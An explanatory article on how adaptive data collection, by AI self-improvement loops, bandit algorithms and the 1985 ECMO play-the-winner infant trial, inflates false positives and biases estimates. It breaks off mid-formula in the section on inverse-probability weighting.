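# Trusting findings when an optimizer chose which experiments to run

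## What changes when results decide the next experiment

Data collection is adaptive when it depends on the data already seen. A doctor who gives the next patient whichever treatment has done better so far collects data adaptively. So does a laboratory robot that picks its next recipe based on the outcomes of earlier ones, or an AI agent that edits a program, measures the effect and then decides what to edit next. Whatever makes these choices, whether a simple rule, an algorithm or an AI agent, is an optimizer. Optimizers save effort by running few experiments on options that look poor. They also break an assumption behind most textbook statistics, that the researcher decided how to collect and analyze the data before looking at any results. When that assumption fails, an average can be systematically too high or too low, and a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can be wrong far more often.

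Autoresearch is a small example. It is a loop in which an AI agent changes a program, runs the new version to get a score, and keeps the change only if the score went up. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the agent in AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's version may edit one file, each training run lasts five minutes, and the score measures how well the resulting language model predicts text it did not train on. In Karpathy's own run, the agent ran 700 experiments and kept 20 changes.

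In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested how such a loop handles an edit that has no effect. They renamed a variable in the training code of a small language model, which leaves the computation unchanged, and compared single runs of the renamed code with fresh single runs of the original. The renamed version won 8 of 20 comparisons, and a keep-if-better rule accepts the edit each time it wins. No run malfunctioned. Training involves randomness, so two runs of the same program give slightly different scores. If each version is run once and any improvement counts, a useless edit should win about half the time. When it wins, the loop records it as an improvement and builds on it.

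### The terms of a single test

The null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect, which here means that renaming the variable doesn't change the average score. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant, or positive, when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One of them is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. An optimizer uses intermediate results all the time, so a small p-value at the end of its search may reflect the search rather than an effect.

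The false-positive rate is how often a test gives a positive result when no effect exists. It is 5% for the conventional test and about 50% for the keep-if-better rule with one run per side. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of positive results that are false. People often confuse it with the false-positive rate, which is the share of tests of non-existent effects that come out positive. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun, who did much to publicise the difference, later accepted some blame for the confusion. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, Colquhoun (2015) noted that specialists in multiple comparisons already used the term "false discovery rate", and that their corrections return the p-value when applied to a single experiment.

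### Where results steer the search

Results can influence research at five points, the most obvious being the choice of which option to sample next. If an option's first results are low by chance, it gets few further trials, so its plain average stays too low even though each measurement was sound.

Results can also determine when experimenting stops. Zanolini and Le describe "luck-fishing", in which a contestant resubmits a useless change until a noisy check accepts it. They simulated a stricter check than the one that passed the renamed variable, with three runs per side and a required margin. A useless change still passed 16% of the time, so the chance of at least one acceptance is about 50% in four independent attempts and 82% in ten. Statisticians call a similar practice within a single experiment optional stopping, in which researchers watch the data accumulate and end the study at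 the first significant p-value.

The choice of which result to report also matters, because the best-looking of many noisy results tends to overstate its true value. This is called the winner's curse. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a system learns to detect faked medical images over 20 rounds of self-improvement. Its best configuration scored 87.0, but two repeats with fresh learning streams scored 76.5 and 74.5. The three runs averaged 79.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from a control that did no learning. Even selecting results by a significance threshold produces the same effect. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) simulated experiments with a true difference of 1.0, and those that reached significance showed an average difference of 1.14.

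Measuring the winner again only partly corrects for luck. In Zanolini and Le's simulated contest, which pays for measured gains, a participant who submitted 100 copies of the current best entry, hoping for lucky scores, earned $16,707 when the runs that won acceptance also set the payment, and $6,172 when fresh runs set it. With fresh runs, the luck that got an entry accepted no longer inflated its reported gain. But useless entries were still accepted, and the contest paid for lucky fresh runs without charging for unlucky ones.

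Results may also shape the analysis. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) gives the examples of adding variables after inspecting a model's diagnostics and redefining an outcome after seeing preliminary results. An analyst can take such forking paths, each of them defensible, without running any test twice. If the write-up omits the alternatives, readers cannot tell how many other results could have been reported. Sosa and Betancourt argue that AI has made this worse because it reduces the effort of producing analyses faster than the effort of validating them.

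The last source of error is reusing the same data to judge later ideas. Self-improving AI systems typically score every candidate on one evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effect of this reuse from the problems above. Picking the best of several candidates and testing over many rounds would both produce false improvements even if each round used fresh cases. With reuse, the agent also writes later candidates in response to earlier scores, so the candidates come to depend on chance features of the evaluation set. In their experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that competing rules accepted were not real improvements.

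The distortion depends heavily on the size of the evaluation set. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions in a loop, then compared the loop's final score with accuracy on questions the search had not used. The loop's score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 evaluation questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

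### The share of positive findings that are true

How much any of this matters for a reader who meets a positive result depends on one more quantity, the prior: the probability, before the test, that the idea under test is right. The share of positive findings that are true is then

(prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate).

The numerator counts real effects that the test detects. The denominator adds non-existent effects that pass by chance. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made a version of this formula famous. It is Bayes' theorem, which is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds that a positive finding is true equal the prior odds times the ratio of power to the false-positive rate. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) calls this ratio the leverage of a test. At 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it is 16.

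Colquhoun illustrates the first case with 1,000 tested ideas, of which 10% are right. The tests detect 80 of the 100 right ideas, but they also give positive results for 5% of the 900 wrong ones, which is 45. So only 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. The false discovery rate is 36%, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. Larger samples barely help, because they don't reduce the 45 false positives. Even with perfect power, only 69% of positive findings would be true.

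If researchers try each idea ten times independently and report the best result, a wrong idea avoids a false positive only if all ten tries come out negative. The probability of that is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the false-positive rate is about 40%. Power rises to almost 100%, because a real effect would be missed only if all ten tries failed to detect it. The leverage falls from 16 to about 2.5, and about 22% of positive findings are true.

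In the third case, an optimizer picks better ideas, so that half of them are right, and tests each one once. Its findings are true 94% of the time.

| Per 1,000 ideas | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prior, one test each | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% prior, best of ten tries | 100 | 361 | 22% |
| 50% prior, one test each | 400 | 25 | 94% |

In two of these rows, selection has opposite effects on the false discovery rate. Selecting what to test lowers it by raising the prior, while selecting what to report raises it by raising the false-positive rate. The ten-try policy finds 20 real effects that single tests would have missed, but it also produces 316 more false positives and requires up to ten times as many experiments. The extra false positives come from selective reporting, not from repeating tests. If researchers tested each idea twice and accepted it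 only when both independent tests were positive, the leverage would be 16 × 16 = 256, and at the same 10% prior about 97% of positive findings would be true. However, they would miss 36 of the 100 real effects.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares selective reporting to fishing. An unskilled angler rarely lands a big fish on a single cast, but one who casts dozens of times and shows only the largest fish will have a big one to show. On this account, the strength of evidence depends on how often the whole procedure, including unreported attempts, would produce a convincing result when there is no real effect.

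The 50% prior is the hard part of the third case to achieve. Pollanen treats the prior as a property of how a field generates its hypotheses, and Ioannidis had already concluded that fields testing many relationships with little preselection should expect fewer of their findings to be true. Better knowledge of a system can raise the prior considerably. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* considers tests with only 30% power, which it describes as common in neuroscience, and shows that raising the prior from 10% to 40% doubles the share of positive results that are true, from 40% to 80%. But that knowledge has to come from a source other than the data used to test the idea. An optimizer that uses the evaluation set to find promising ideas, then tests them on the same set, raises the false-positive rate, whatever its effect on the prior.

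The prior also changes during a search. In one of Hu and Tang's tasks, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a crude one-sentence instruction improved on it. After that first step, only 4% to 39% of rewrites across their settings beat the version they were meant to replace. With a conventional test at 80% power, 40% of positive findings would be true at a 4% prior and 91% at a 39% prior. Many loops are less strict. With a false-positive rate of 50%, the leverage cannot exceed 2, and at a 10% prior at most 18% of accepted changes would be real. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) measured something close to this in agents that kept every apparent gain. They made 13 to 21 changes to themselves per run, and an audit without the sampling randomness judged 72% to 100% of those changes false. With any of several statistical acceptance tests, agents made fewer than one change per run.

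People dispute the numbers that go into the formula. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, objected that Colquhoun's 10% assumes scientists guess wrong nine times in ten; at a prior of 55%, the false discovery rate is about 5%, which is less alarming. In Ioannidis's calculation, a 50% prior yields only 85% true findings, rather than 94%, if researchers report as positive a tenth of the analyses that should have come out negative. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) takes up the more basic complaint that the formula divides hypotheses into true and false, when real effects come in all sizes. Sun and colleagues handle this by choosing a threshold and counting a change as false unless its true improvement exceeds it. That seems reasonable, and it doesn't change the direction of any of the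 three cases.

### Noise, systematic error and gaming

The formula treats false positives as accidents of chance. Some of them are not, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Noise is variation between repeated measurements of the same thing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares checking for it to measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. For a language model, that means training it again with the same data and settings but a different random seed. In that paper, the spread between such runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Because noise averages out, researchers can reduce it with more runs or with fresh runs of the winning candidate.

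Systematic measurement error, which an instrument repeats every time, becomes more dangerous with more data. Pollanen proves this for observational studies in which an unmeasured factor biases the estimate in one direction. Suppose the bias is a tenth of a standard deviation and the true effect is zero. A one-sided test at the 5% level then gives a false positive 26% of the time with 100 observations, 64% with 400 and 99% with 1,600. In the limit, every test comes out positive, so a positive finding leaves the probability of a real effect at its prior value. Only a different instrument or a better design helps. Pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, does not correct the error, and neither does a held-out test scored with the same instrument. An optimizer can make the error worse because it selects candidates that the instrument overrates.

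Gaming is deliberate action to raise a score without improving what the score stands for. Zanolini and Le describe a public circuit design contest, ECDSA.Fail, whose scorer has no run-to-run noise, so the same submission always gets the same score. The scorer derives its 9,024 test inputs from the submitted file, which contains a 48-bit number that has no effect on the circuit. Contestants could try different numbers on their own machines until they got favourable inputs. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed only this number. Rerunning the scorer would never have exposed them. Zanolini and Le's remedy is to draw the test inputs after submission, from randomness that contestants cannot search in advance.

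Gaming and noise can occur together. A contestant who keeps resubmitting a change that only renames a variable until it passes is using noise to game the contest. Enough fresh runs will show that the change yields no gain, whatever the contestant's motive.

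## A 1985 trial of infant life support that favoured the winning treatment

In medicine, the usual reason for adjusting an experiment as results come in is ethical. If one treatment seems to be saving more lives, doctors are reluctant to keep assigning patients to the other. An early trial designed with this concern in mind tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support for newborns with failing lungs. A machine drains the infant's blood, adds oxygen and pumps it back so the lungs can rest. The conventional alternative was a ventilator and drugs.

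*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes the trial, which enrolled infants at the University of Michigan from October 1982 to April 1984. In the team's earlier work with ECMO, 28 of 40 dying infants who weighed more than 2 kg had survived. The trial's entry criteria aimed to select infants with at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment. The team felt compelled to run a randomized trial, but did not want to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the patients.

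### How the urn worked

Their compromise was the randomized play-the-winner rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn started with one ECMO ball and one conventional ball. For each new infant, the statisticians drew a ball at random, assigned the treatment it stood for and put the ball back. If the infant survived, they added a ball for the treatment the infant had received. If the infant died, they added one for the other treatment. Once they had added ten balls for one treatment, randomization would stop and all later infants would receive that treatment.

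The first infant drew ECMO, at even odds, and survived, so the urn then held two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second infant drew conventional treatment, a 1 in 3 chance, and died, so the statisticians added another ECMO ball, which raised the chance of drawing ECMO to 3 in 4. The third to tenth infants all drew ECMO and survived. Each survival added another ECMO ball, so the chance of drawing ECMO had reached 10 in 11 by the tenth infant, whose survival brought the number of added ECMO balls to ten. Two more infants then received ECMO under the stopping rule and survived, although the paper's abstract counts all twelve as randomized. All eleven infants who received ECMO survived, and the only infant who received conventional treatment died.

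Such a lopsided split was fairly likely with this urn. If ECMO saved every infant and conventional treatment saved none, at most one of the first ten infants would receive conventional treatment in 36% of trials. Starting with three balls of each type would reduce that to 13%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

One death is very weak evidence about conventional treatment. Even if that treatment saved 95% of such infants, a lone control patient would die 5% of the time. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that early critics also pointed out that this infant was the most severely ill in the study. Bartlett and colleagues therefore relied on past experience. By November 1984 they had treated 19 eligible infants with ECMO, including eight after the trial, and all had survived.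 From this they calculated, with 99% confidence, that ECMO's true survival rate was at least 78.5%, far above what they had seen with conventional treatment. The calculation doesn't depend on the urn, but the comparison assumes that earlier patients were similar.

The rule also used only outcomes known within days. "Survival" meant leaving hospital, and three of the eleven ECMO survivors died later.

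### Five p-values for twelve infants

A p-value is a probability over hypothetical repetitions of an experiment, so the analyst has to decide which repetitions to count. In the Michigan trial, this decision changes the p-value greatly. *On Inferences from Wei Biased Coin Design for Clinical-Trials* (Begg, 1990) compared five p-values for the twelve infants.

| How treatments are assigned | What stays the same in every repetition | p-value |
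|---|---|---|
| Complete randomization, ignoring the urn | Neither the number of deaths nor the group sizes, jointly | 0.001 |
| Urn | The order of deaths and survivals | 0.051 |
| Complete randomization, ignoring the urn | One death and one control infant | 0.083 |
| Urn | One death and one control infant | 0.28 |
| Urn | The order of deaths and survivals, and one control infant | 0.62 |

The statistician L. J. Wei, a co-inventor of the rule, calculated the 0.051. His calculation assumes that treatment makes no difference, so the second infant would have died and the other eleven would have survived in any case. The urn would assign all eleven survivors to ECMO with probability 1/26 + 1/78, or 0.051. The 1/26 is the probability that this happens with the infant who died on conventional treatment, and the 1/78 is the probability that it happens with that infant on ECMO as well. The same calculation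 for only the ten infants assigned by the urn gives 0.064.

The 0.083 is 1/12, the chance that the only control infant is the one who died, if each of the twelve infants is equally likely to be the control.

To get 0.62, the analyst counts only repetitions in which the second infant dies and exactly one infant receives conventional treatment. In 62% of these, the infant who died is the control, because a death on conventional treatment adds an ECMO ball and makes a second control less likely, whereas a death on ECMO adds a conventional ball. The trial's only death was in the control group, so no possible result under these conditions could have produced a smaller p-value, and the test could never have found an effect. The imbalance between the groups is itself evidence, because the urn tends to produce it when one treatment does better, and fixing the group sizes discards that evidence. This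 makes 0.051 easier to defend than 0.62, though it is hardly strong evidence. Begg questioned whether such designs and such small samples were appropriate for important medical trials.

### Two later trials

Ware and medical colleagues in Boston concluded that the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO. Their own trial, which began in February 1986, had two stages. In the first, they randomized infants in blocks of four, two to each treatment. Once four infants had died in either group, they would stop randomizing and give all later infants the other treatment.

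Nineteen infants had been treated by the time of the fourth death on conventional treatment. Six of the ten on conventional treatment had survived, as had all nine on ECMO. In the second stage, 19 of 20 infants survived on ECMO. For the randomized infants alone, the one-sided p-value was 0.054. The journal printed Ware's article with replies from other statisticians, one of whom thought randomization had stopped too early. In *Comment*, Begg (1989) gave a two-sided p-value of 0.09 and calculated that it would have been 0.21 if one more infant on conventional treatment had survived, or 0.31 if one ECMO infant had died.

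The Boston trial also showed the risk of relying on past patients for comparison. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 infants (85%) with severe disease who were treated conventionally at the two Boston hospitals died. In the trial, 40% of the conventionally treated infants died. Chance could explain the gap, but Ware acknowledged that the team had found those 13 by searching the records for subgroups with high mortality. Choosing a subgroup for its high death rate tends to overstate the underlying risk, which is a form of the winner's curse.

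A much larger British trial, *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996), later compared referral to an ECMO centre with continued conventional care in 185 infants from 55 hospitals. Infants allocated to ECMO were 0.55 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77, p = 0.0005).

| Trial | Deaths, ECMO | Deaths, conventional treatment |
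|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, randomized stage | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, second stage | 1 of 20 | none treated |
| United Kingdom | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

The Michigan trial had picked the better treatment, but its apparent effect, 100% survival against 0%, was far too large. Differences between the patients explain part of the gap between trials. The British trial included 35 infants with a diaphragmatic hernia, most of whom died, and the Boston trial excluded that condition. Figures in Elbourne, Field and Mugford's 2002 review, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, imply that without those infants the British death rates were 23% with ECMO and 49% with conventional care. They pooled four trials and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56%. They also warned that the Michigan, Boston and British trials had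 all stopped early, which tends to happen at a random high and may exaggerate the benefit. The advantage still persisted in the British trial, where the risk of death or severe disability by age four was 38% lower with ECMO.

The Michigan design spared infants within the trial, but it may have delayed the treatment's acceptance elsewhere. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, wrote that the poor quality of the two early American trials held back wider use of neonatal ECMO. Armitage and Coad (1989), in *Comment*, had feared a similar outcome. They argued that the more strongly a trial favours the apparent winner, the less precisely it estimates the difference between treatments, and that an imprecise estimate may be slower to change medical practice.

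### Does the selection rule matter?

Some statisticians denied that the urn should affect the analysis at all. Their argument rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in an experiment lies in the likelihood: the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the unknown quantities. In this case the unknowns are the survival rate on ECMO, *p*, and the survival rate on conventional treatment, *q*. For the ten infants assigned by the urn, the probability of the whole record is

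(1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11) × *p*⁹(1 − *q*).

The bracket contains the probabilities of the draws, which multiply to 1/22. The rest is the probability of nine survivals on ECMO and one death on conventional treatment. Each draw depended on *p* and *q* only through the earlier results, which everyone can see, so the factor of 1/22 is the same for every pair of survival rates and cancels when an analyst compares them. A known stopping rule that depends only on the recorded data cancels too. The same outcomes would have provided the same evidence if the team had planned from the start to treat nine infants with ECMO and one conventionally.

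Bayesian analysis, which multiplies the likelihood by a prior, follows this principle. Ware had used it to defend ending randomization in Boston after 19 infants. Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same priors to the ten Michigan infants. Each prior gave equal weight to ECMO being better, worse or the same. The probability that ECMO was better came to 90% with a prior that left out earlier patients and 99.96% with one based on past mortality in Boston. Royall concluded that the Boston team should not have randomized any infant to conventional treatment. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, agreed that the evidence was already ample.

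The frequentist reply concerns how often a procedure goes wrong. Ware (1989), in *Rejoinder*, pointed out that if the two treatments were equally good, the Michigan procedure had a 50% chance of selecting each. Hospitals that relied on it would often adopt new treatments that were no improvement. An AI agent that keeps any edit with a better score has the same false-positive rate. Berry objected that the 50% would apply whatever the data looked like, even if a trial happened to give each treatment to equal numbers of infants and every failure occurred under the same treatment.

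The 50% is a probability over all the results a trial might produce if the treatments were equal, while Royall's 90% is a probability over the possible truths, given the observed results. A regulator deciding which procedures to allow needs something like the first number, while a doctor with one patient and one set of results needs the second. The second number's reliability depends on the prior used to calculate it.

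The design can also affect an estimate's error rate. For the difference in survival rates in Boston, Ware's likelihood-based method gave a lower 95% confidence limit of 13.1 percentage points. Lin and Wei (1989), in *Comment*, took account of the allocation and stopping rules and got a limit of 3.5 points. Ware accepted this as an improvement. The disagreement shrinks in larger trials. Wei, Smythe and colleagues (1990), in *Statistical Inference with Data-Dependent Treatment Allocation Rules*, insisted that analysts should not ignore the design, but found that likelihood-ratio intervals were not very sensitive to it and performed well in moderate-sized trials.

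The cancellation in the likelihood is mathematically correct, but a Bayesian can use it only if the analysis includes all the data that steered the choices. Selection does not cancel for someone who sees only the winning treatment's results. It also does not cancel if doctors act on unrecorded impressions of how sick an infant is. Ware noted that a Bayesian must then model how patients came to receive their treatments. This was a practical concern in both American trials, where investigators asked for consent only after randomization and only from parents of infants assigned to ECMO. Elbourne and colleagues warned that staff who already knew the assignment could influence who took part.

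The prior must also be sensible. In Royall's calculation, changing the prior reduced the probability that ECMO was no better from 10% to 0.04% with the same data. Begg objected that the prior based on past mortality treated historical data as if they were as reliable as randomized data. The Michigan trial had only one control infant, so its data could do little to correct a bad prior.

Finally, the model has to be right. The likelihood above assumes that each treatment's survival rate stayed constant throughout the trial, which is a strong assumption in a hospital where staff are learning to use a new machine.

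### Drift over time

Berry illustrates the problem with a commuter who takes route A to work for a week, needing about 30 minutes each day, then route B for a week, needing about 20. Route B may be faster, or traffic may have been lighter in the second week. The data cannot show which, whether the commuter chose the order or a coin happened to produce it, and Berry argued that the analysis should be the same in both cases.

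Adaptive allocation creates a milder version of this confusion whenever conditions change. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, but better nursing raises survival from 40% among a trial's first 100 patients to 80% among the next 100. Each treatment gets 50 of the first 100 patients. By chance, A looks slightly better, so it gets 90 of the next 100. On average, 92 of A's 140 patients survive, or 66%, against 28 of B's 60, or 47%. The 19-point difference comes entirely from timing, because A received a larger share of its patients in the better period. More patients under the same scheme would make the false difference look more certain.

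In Boston, the mix of patients changed between stages. Infants born at other hospitals made up four of the nine on ECMO in the randomized stage and 15 of the 20 in the second. These infants seemed to be at higher risk, since all four control infants who died came from this group, so the change probably put ECMO at a disadvantage. Armitage and Coad said that without this disadvantage they would have been only moderately impressed by the results, and that a shift toward lower-risk infants would have made the trial very difficult to interpret. In their simulations, modest trends did little harm when allocation changed gradually. They worried more about a sudden change in patients that coincided with a sudden switch in treatment.

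The main protection against drift is to use concurrent controls, which means treating some patients with each option throughout the trial. At any given time, both groups then have the same nursing, equipment and mix of patients. Assigning patients in blocks makes the comparison easier. If every block of four has two patients on each treatment, a change between blocks affects both treatments equally. If the allocation must adapt, analysts can compare patients within periods when the allocation probabilities stayed fixed. This removes the difference in the example above, since both treatments have 40% survival in the first period and 80% in the second. Wei's replay of the urn is another safeguard, because it keeps every outcome in its original place in the sequence, so drift alone does not raise its false-positive rate.

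A minimum allocation to each treatment ensures that there are enough patients to compare. Lin and Wei planned to begin a future trial with two balanced blocks of four, guaranteeing four patients on each treatment, then use those eight results to fill an urn for assigning the rest. One treatment could still receive few later patients if the other did much better. Begg preferred to keep the allocation balanced until the results were conclusive, then stop and publish. In retrospect, that might have required few extra patients in Boston. Ware calculated that a conventional trial with the same aims would have needed only 20 infants, ten per group, which was one more than the randomized stage enrolled. The team had rejected that design because, at the mortality they expected, eight or more of the ten control infants might have died.

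## A two-option bandit experiment, worked through

The urn in the Michigan trial was an early solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts, plays one at a time and sees only the result of that play. Playing a poor machine to learn about it uses up a play that could have gone to a better one. A bandit algorithm is an optimizer that chooses which machine, or more generally which option, to try next. Many aim for low regret, the total payout lost compared with choosing the best option every time.

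People often use data from bandit algorithms to estimate how good each option is, though the algorithms are not designed for that. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give the example of a company that lets a bandit algorithm choose web ads to get more clicks, then wants to know how effective each ad was. A three-trial experiment is enough to show what goes wrong.

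### Three trials, four cases

Options A and B each pay 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise, so the true average of each is 0.5. The experimenter tries each option once, then uses the third trial on whichever paid more, flipping a coin if they tie. The first two trials have four equally likely outcomes.

**Both pay 1.** If B gets the third trial in the coin flip, A's average stays at 1. If A gets it, A's average becomes 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, or 0.75 in expectation. Averaged over the coin flip, A's expected average is 0.875. The option that misses the third trial still has an average of 1, so the higher of the two final averages is always 1.

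**When A returns 1 and B returns 0 on their first trials**, A gets the third trial and its average ends at 1 or 0.5, which is 0.75 in expectation. Either way, A's average is higher than B's.

**A returns 0 and B returns 1.** B gets the third trial, and A's average stays at 0. B's average is higher, with an expected value of 0.75.

**Both pay 0.** A gets the third trial half the time. That trial pays half the time, which raises A's average to 0.5, so A's expected average is 0.125. The higher of the two final averages is 0.5 if the third trial pays and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.25.

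| First results (A, B) | Third trial goes to | Expected average of A | Expected average of the best-looking option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | coin flip | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | A | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0 | coin flip | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the four cases | | **0.4375** | **0.6875** |

Someone who decided in advance to report A's average would understate A's true value by 0.0625 in expectation, while someone who reported whichever option looked better at the end would overstate that option's true value by 0.1875 in expectation. The option that looked worse would have an expected average of only 0.1875, even though the two options are equally good.

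A's average comes out low because A usually gets another trial after a 1, which pulls its average back toward 0.5, but usually not after a 0.

### What adapts determines the direction

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under a broad class of rules that meet two conditions. If the rule would choose an option with a given average, it must also choose that option if its average were higher. And when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Most common bandit algorithms meet both conditions, so every option's average is too low in expectation or, at best, unbiased. More data may not remove the bias. In one simulation, the rule always chose the option with the best average so far, from two options with true averages of 1.0 and 0.75. The bias was still −0.2 after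 1,000 trials, because this rule can permanently abandon an option after a bad start.

The title of that paper is broader than its theorem, which applies to an option named in advance at a time fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called it misleading for practitioners, who often look at the options that did well, at a moment the data helped to choose. They separated three ways in which an experiment can adapt, and defined an "optimistic" version of each:

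- Sampling is optimistic if a higher result from an option would lead the rule to try that option more often.
- Stopping is optimistic if a higher result would end the experiment sooner.
- Choosing is optimistic if a higher result would make the analyst more likely to report on that option.

Optimistic sampling on its own biases averages downward. Optimistic stopping or optimistic choosing on its own biases them upward. For an option named in advance, the bias is

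bias = −Cov(average, number of trials) / expected number of trials,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In the example, A gets 1.5 trials in expectation, and the covariance between its average and its number of trials is 0.09375. Dividing gives a bias of −0.0625, as in the table.

The formula also explains the bias that stopping causes. Suppose an experimenter alternates between A and B and stops as soon as A first pays 1. The sampling is not adaptive, but A's average is now high exactly when its number of trials is low, so the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. A's expected average is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

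For optimistic choosing, the bias grows with the number of options. If all options are equally good and each gets one equally noisy measurement, the highest of three measurements overstates the option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. The figure is 1.5 for ten options and 2.5 for a hundred, so reporting the best score from many AI alignment methods is risky even if every measurement is sound.

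When sampling, stopping and choosing all adapt to the data, the net bias can be positive or negative. One well-known algorithm, lil'UCB, looks for the best option and stops once it has tried one option far more than the rest. Shin and colleagues showed that the average of the option it reports is always too high in expectation. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nie and colleagues, who had noted the contrast with the winner's curse. They explained that the best-looking option tends to be overrated, but which option looks best varies from run to run, and any particular option is underrated on average across all runs.

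Analysts can introduce a further bias after the experiment ends by reporting an option's average from an earlier moment, perhaps when it peaked. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) call this rewinding in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*.

The direction of the bias can also differ between the options an experiment accepts and those it rejects. In *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) consider a company that tests several prototypes of an online service. It declares a prototype promising if its average revenue crosses an upper boundary during the test, and otherwise discards it. Across all outcomes, each prototype's average is too high in expectation. Among discarded prototypes, however, the average is too low in expectation, because a prototype is more likely to be discarded when its revenue happens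 to be low. Discarded prototypes therefore tend to be better than they look.

### How large the bias is in longer experiments

A bias of 0.0625 matters little if it vanishes with a few hundred more trials. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, worked out how quickly it shrinks for a group of algorithms that includes UCB1, one of the standard ones. At trial *t*, UCB1 picks the option with the highest value of

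average + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for options it has rarely tried. UCB1 is stable, which means that in a long experiment, the number of trials each option gets is nearly the same from one run to the next. Stability is what makes ordinary confidence intervals approximately valid in large samples.

The bias is worst when several options tie for best, because small chance differences then shift many trials from one to another. For each of *m* tied options, it is approximately

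−2(1 − 1/*m*)σ² / (√(2 ln *T*) × √*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result and *T* is the total number of trials. If UCB1 ran the two coin-flip options for 1,000 trials, this formula would put each average about 0.003 too low. That is much less than 0.0625, but the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is only about 0.022. The bias is therefore 13% of the standard error, and this share falls only as fast as 1/√(ln *T*), which is extremely slow. For an option that is clearly worse than the best, the bias is much smaller than the standard error, and the main problem is that the algorithm gives it few trials. For a single best option, the bias is smaller still.

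The effect on a test depends on the direction of the errors it counts. Wang and colleagues consider three tied options after 1,000 trials. A one-sided 5% test of whether one of them is worse than some stated value has a true false-positive rate of about 6.8%, and ten times as many trials reduce it only to about 6.6%. A test of whether the option is better than the stated value gives too few false positives. In a two-sided test the leading errors cancel, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval still contains the truth about 95% of the time, but when it misses, it is more likely to be too low than too high. An analyst who knows how many options are tied and how variable their results are can correct the one-sided tests by shifting their thresholds.

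An algorithm can also reduce the bias by exploring more, but within this family, halving the bias relative to the standard error quadruples the regret.

Thompson sampling, another popular algorithm, can be unstable. It picks each option with the probability that that option is best, given the data so far. If two options are equally good, it may favour either for a long time, and the split between them varies greatly from run to run. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) modifies the algorithm to make the split predictable, so ordinary intervals become valid again in large samples.

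Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, show that the timing of the adaptation matters too. Suppose an experimenter splits the early trials evenly between two equally good options, then favours the leader while still giving the other a fixed share. The effect of the adaptation disappears and ordinary confidence intervals become accurate if the early phase is a vanishing fraction of the whole experiment, but the intervals remain inaccurate however long the experiment runs if the early phase is half of it.

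### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the algorithm chooses at random with known probabilities, an analyst can correct the bias with inverse-probability weighting. The estimate for option A is

(1/*T*) × the sum, over the trials in which A was chosen, of *Y*ₜ / *e*ₜ,

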